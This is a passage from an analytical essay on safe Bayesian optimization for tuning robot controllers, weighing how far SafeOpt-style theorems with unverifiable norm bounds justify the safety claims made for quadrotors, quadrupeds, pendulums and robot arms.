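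This is correct for the 2015 quadrotor, because its β of 2 was too small even for a norm of zero, but it is less clear for the quadruped that Widmer and colleagues tuned in 2023. The following figures assume that the quadruped's multiplier was 16, as the printed formula implies, and that its noise settings were like those of the one-gain robot. By the older and less demanding of the two bounds given earlier, the noise alone requires a multiplier of 4.2 after fifty trials at one setting, which leaves room for a norm of 11.8. After fifty trials at unrelated settings it requires 15.5, which leaves room for a norm of 0.5. The function with a cliff in the one-gain example had a norm of at least 4.1, so a multiplier of 16 could have covered a fairly irregular function without anyone knowing it.

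Even a large β doesn't ensure that the formal guarantee applies. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the robot's function may lie outside the kernel's family of functions, even if the user has picked the right type of kernel and only the length scale is wrong. The function then has no finite norm under that kernel, so no choice of *B* is large enough.

The conditions are also sufficient for safety but not necessary. If β is below the theoretical value, the proof no longer applies, but the intervals may still contain the function. Fiedler and colleagues' 2025 summary for control engineers reports that, in numerical tests, a valid bound gave intervals only slightly wider than those from the usual rules of thumb. Computing that bound requires the function's norm, which a robotics team doesn't know, so the team can't use this result to check its own β.

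### What counted as safe

The claim that the robots stayed safe means different things in different experiments. For the 2015 quadrotor, it means the drone never flew much worse than at the start. For the quadruped, it means joint errors stayed within an unstated limit, and for the race cars, it means collisions stayed within an energy budget. The claim leaves out the 2016 run that ended in a crash and anything that happened while the teams were choosing their settings. Teams whose robots broke early may also never have published their results.

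This weakens the sceptic's argument, which depends on the robots having been safe in some sense that matters. It equally weakens Sukhija and colleagues' defence of GoSafeOpt. They grant that the assumptions are hard to verify but reply that teams have applied such methods successfully and safely in many areas, citing five works. If each work defined safety in its own way, the five can't be counted together as one long safety record.

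### What the other explanations leave over

Starting controllers and backups could explain why the experiments stayed safe, but that doesn't show that they did. Competing search methods failed on the pendulum, the simulated arm and the simulated quadruped, even though they often had similar starting points and constraints. Those comparisons were imperfect, mostly because the teams changed more than one thing at a time.

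A simulation by Vignola and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the cautious rule. Their algorithm draws many plausible models of the robot from a GP and accepts a controller only if it meets the cost limit in all of them. A second version checked the limit only in the GP's average prediction. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart, each repeated five times. The full algorithm met the limit in every round of learning, while the version that ignored uncertainty exceeded it on both tasks.

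The physics of some robots may also explain why their experiments stayed safe. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) reviews control barrier functions, a different way of proving safety that limits how fast a robot may approach danger. Kim finds that some demonstrations use systems that stay safe when the controller does nothing. For example, if a robot's velocity follows its commands exactly, a zero command stops it, and simple geometric limits are enough to prevent collisions with fixed obstacles. Physics can't explain the safety of the flying or balancing experiments in this way, because a drone falls without thrust and an upright pendulum falls without control. The GoSafeOpt arm is harder to classify. Kim's simple case doesn't apply directly, because the controller acted through forces on a body with inertia, but an arm is still far easier to stop than a drone.

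The sceptic can accept all of this and add the cautious rule to the list of explanations. A rule that avoids uncertain settings may well have prevented violations, but the β it used was not supported by any theorem. The third premise is hard to refute in this revised form, and the argument then depends on whether a theorem can be useful when its guarantee does not apply.

### What a theorem does when its guarantee is not in force

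SafeOpt's rule of trying only settings whose pessimistic value passes the threshold came out of the theory, because the proof requires it. The sceptic may answer that any engineer could think of subtracting two standard deviations, which is fair for the basic rule but less convincing for the details.

The proof behind GoSafeOpt's backup rule provides a correction that is useful whether or not anyone knows the norm bound. In the earlier illustration, the hand had to stay within 5 centimetres of a path recorded in a safe trial. If each position reading can be wrong by up to 1 centimetre, the correct limit is 3 centimetres, because the current position and the recorded one can both be wrong. Sukhija and colleagues subtract both errors in their proof, whereas an engineer might subtract only one and allow 4 centimetres.

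The theory also predicts how a run will go wrong. If the assumed norm is too small, the robot should violate its constraint, and if it is too large, exploration should stall. In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues saw both failures on an artificial function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials when they assumed a norm of 1. When they assumed 25, it stayed safe but didn't find the optimum in the trials available. So a team whose robot keeps repeating the seed trial knows which settings to suspect.

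Uncertainty about the conditions reduces a guarantee's value without removing it. If a team believes with probability *q* that every condition holds, then

$$P(\text{no violation})\ge q\,(1-\delta)$$

With *q* = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 89 percent. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises it only to 90 percent, so the team would gain more from checking its assumptions than from choosing a smaller δ. With *q* = 0.1, the bound is below 10 percent, which is too low to be useful in practice. How much this reply supports the theory therefore depends on *q*, and no team has published a value for it.

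Kim reports a similar case from the related theory of barrier functions. In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, a reward based on these functions improved the robot's behaviour but gave no formal guarantee. Kim calls such systems "safety-informed", because the robot can still trade safety against reward. The label also suits a SafeOpt run with a rule-of-thumb β, although SafeOpt treats its safe set as a hard limit. If being safety-informed makes a robot safer, the fourth premise is false as stated. The sceptic can still say that the benefit comes from the ideas in the theorem and does not depend on the theorem being true for that robot.

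### Where the researchers stand

Fiedler and colleagues hold that safety should rest only on assumptions a user can interpret and defend. They are concerned with robots that must not fail even once. If a team finds a good β by trial and error and then reports a run without failures, it has in effect used a different algorithm, one that includes the tuning trials. They prefer a limit on the slope, which describes how sensitive the robot is to a change in its settings and is a kind of limit control engineers have used for decades. The weakness of this position is that an engineer can understand what the limit means and still not know its value.

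Sukhija and colleagues accept the gap between theory and practice and call for research to close it, but they defend the regularity assumption as realistic. They argue that similar controllers usually behave similarly, and that where they don't, "such behavior is undesirable, and therefore rare". Hand tuning supports their case, since an engineer who adjusts a gain in small steps relies on the same assumption without writing it down. It seems odd, then, to reject the algorithm because its assumption is explicit. But the engineer also watches the robot and can stop when it begins to shake. Sharp changes also tend to occur near the limit of stability, so they may be common where safety is at stake even if they are rare overall.

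Tokmak and colleagues want to estimate the missing constant, the norm bound, from data. They concede that their method imposes a prior belief on the robot's function, but reply that choosing a norm bound in advance does too. If every method needs prior knowledge, a method that can revise it as trials come in has a real advantage. However, all the trials come from settings the algorithm considers safe, so they may show no sign of a sharp drop further out. The estimate then depends on whether the random functions the computer generates happen to include such drops.

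*SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on formally verified controllers, credits some GP methods with rigorous guarantees but describes them as slow to compute and limited to tuning a few parameters. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) lists reliable uncertainty estimates, which β is supposed to provide, among the practical problems that remain open. It also calls for advances in real-time safety filtering, in which software checks each command and changes it only if it would be unsafe. Schoellig and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that theory gives structure to learning. Their overview table lists a controller tuned by Bayesian optimization as inheriting properties from its own design, so some of its safety may come from control theory unrelated to GPs.

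### The cost of caution

An algorithm that never leaves its seed avoids failures during learning but doesn't improve the controller, which can leave the robot less safe later. When Widmer and colleagues pushed their quadruped, it tended to fall with the starting gains and stayed upright with the tuned ones. *SMC-ES* distinguishes safe exploration, which avoids failures during learning, from safe deployment, which concerns the finished controller, and a stalled search can achieve the first without the second.

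Stalling becomes more likely as the number of parameters grows. In 2025 Tokmak and colleagues tested SafeOpt on simulated robots with up to eight parameters. On the two largest tasks it hardly explored, even with a small assumed norm, which they blame on the coarse grid of settings. The first-step calculation given earlier shows why a coarse grid prevents exploration. With β = 2, an idealized seed score and their length scale of 0.1, the first safe set extends about 0.06 from the seed in a search box of width 1. If the grid has ten values per parameter, the nearest neighbour is 0.11 away, outside the safe set. Bringing a neighbour inside it takes 18 values per parameter, or about 11 billion combinations for eight parameters.

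To address this, the algorithm draws small cubes around each past trial and estimates a separate norm in each cube. A steep change elsewhere in the search box then no longer makes the algorithm cautious near the seed, and each small cube can have a fine grid. The experiment on the real pendulum used three cubes around each trial, with widths of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The safety proof still holds if its assumptions are true for each local piece of the function.

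A safety filter can speed up learning. Schoellig and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to swing up a pole on a cart, with and without a filter that kept the cart within a permitted range. The filtered version stayed within the range and reached high scores after fewer interactions, probably because a trial ended whenever the cart ran too far, so the filter prevented wasted trials. SafeOpt has no such advantage on a robot whose bad trials score poorly but aren't cut short.

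### Evidence for running a robot unattended

The most demanding use of the theory is to justify letting a robot explore unsupervised. Every condition of the theory must then hold for that particular robot, and someone needs good reason to believe this before the first trial. The safety constraint must also reflect actual harm.

Kim's advice on stating such claims applies equally well to GPs. A team should specify which states it calls safe, over what range it makes the claim, and whether the claim covers the time between measurements. It should also call a safety function a "candidate" until it has verified the theorem's conditions. Otherwise, Kim argues, the reasoning is circular, since it assumes that a safe controller exists and concludes that the robot is safe. The SafeOpt theorem avoids this circularity because it starts from one safe setting and derives the safety of others. But those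 other settings are also only candidates if nobody has checked the norm bound.

Kim also warns that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next, and notes that demonstrations typically rely on ten to a hundred. Kim is right that a million successes would not prove a system safe, but the warning understates their value as evidence. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would be about three in a million, which for many machines is better evidence than a theorem with unchecked conditions. Running a million trials at one per minute, day and night, would take almost two years, and the results would not protect the robot during the first trials, when a team most needs a theorem.

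Some conditions are much easier to check than a norm bound. Kim uses the example of a vehicle heading for a wall at a distance *p*, with a maximum braking deceleration *u*. It can avoid the wall only if its speed is at most

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{2\,u\,p}$$

With half a metre to stop and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the speed limit is 1 metre per second. An engineer can measure the braking on a test stand and add a margin for errors and delays. For unattended operation, there is currently more reason to trust a backup controller based on a calculation like this than a GP's safe set. Engineers can then use the GP to choose the trials and rely on the backup controller for safety.

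### Evidence for supervised tuning

Many teams want only a tuning method that rarely breaks things while an engineer stands by, which is much less than a guarantee of safety. Sukhija and colleagues seem to have this use in mind when they describe δ as the designer's tolerance for unsafe trials and advise choosing β to suit the task. For this use, the theorem's conditions don't have to hold, and the method only has to do better than the alternatives, including tuning by hand.

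Avoiding failures does not always justify the extra trials. Fiedler and colleagues observe that if a crash spoils only one trial, a method that tolerates crashes can explore more boldly and find better controllers. The 2021 pendulum experiment allows an estimate of the break-even point. The rival algorithm needed 23 trials on average and failed 8.5 times, while GoSafe never failed but spent 120 trials on its first two stages. GoSafe therefore used at least 97 more trials to avoid 8.5 failures, or about 11 trials per failure. The rival algorithm is faster if resetting the pendulum after a fall takes less time than 11 trials, but GoSafe is clearly the better choice if a fall means a week of repairs.

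Such estimates require comparable results, which are scarce. In 2026, Stenger and colleagues found no standard benchmark problems for controller tuning, and they have begun to build a small collection. Schoellig and colleagues want benchmark results to include how much prior knowledge each method requires, along with its performance and safety. This would help to show whether a cautious algorithm is better or merely had a better starting point. Other teams' work is also often hard to repeat. Of the 182 papers in the conference series that Schoellig and colleagues reviewed, only 38 came with open-source code.

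### Evidence for guiding algorithm design

A theorem can also help researchers design an algorithm, even if its guarantee doesn't hold on any robot. The evidence for this is a comparison between versions of the algorithm with and without the feature based on the theorem.

Vignola and colleagues offer the clearest case. Their proof requires that at least one of the sampled models be close to the real robot. With *d* state variables and a norm bound *B*, the number of samples must be at least

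$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\left(1-e^{-d\left(\frac{1}{2}B^2+\varphi\right)}\right)}$$

where φ depends on the kernel and on how close the sample has to be. Take δ = 0.01, *B* = 3 and an invented φ of 2. With one state variable, the algorithm needs about 3,060 samples. With four, as for a pole on a cart, it needs about 900 billion. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice. The number is useless as a setting, but the principle behind it, that a controller must be safe in every sampled model, is what separated the safe version from the unsafe one in their simulations. They then used the same principle with neural networks on a real race car, where the theorem no longer applied.

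A team can also use a proof to work out which shortcuts preserve safety. Sukhija and colleagues wanted GoSafeOpt to start looking for distant safe regions before it had fully explored the first one, and to compare the robot's state with only some of its recorded states. Their analysis indicated that both changes could keep GoSafeOpt from finding the best controller but would not invalidate the safety guarantee. The second change, for example, only makes the backup take over sooner. Without the proof, they would have had to test the safety of these changes on the robot arm.
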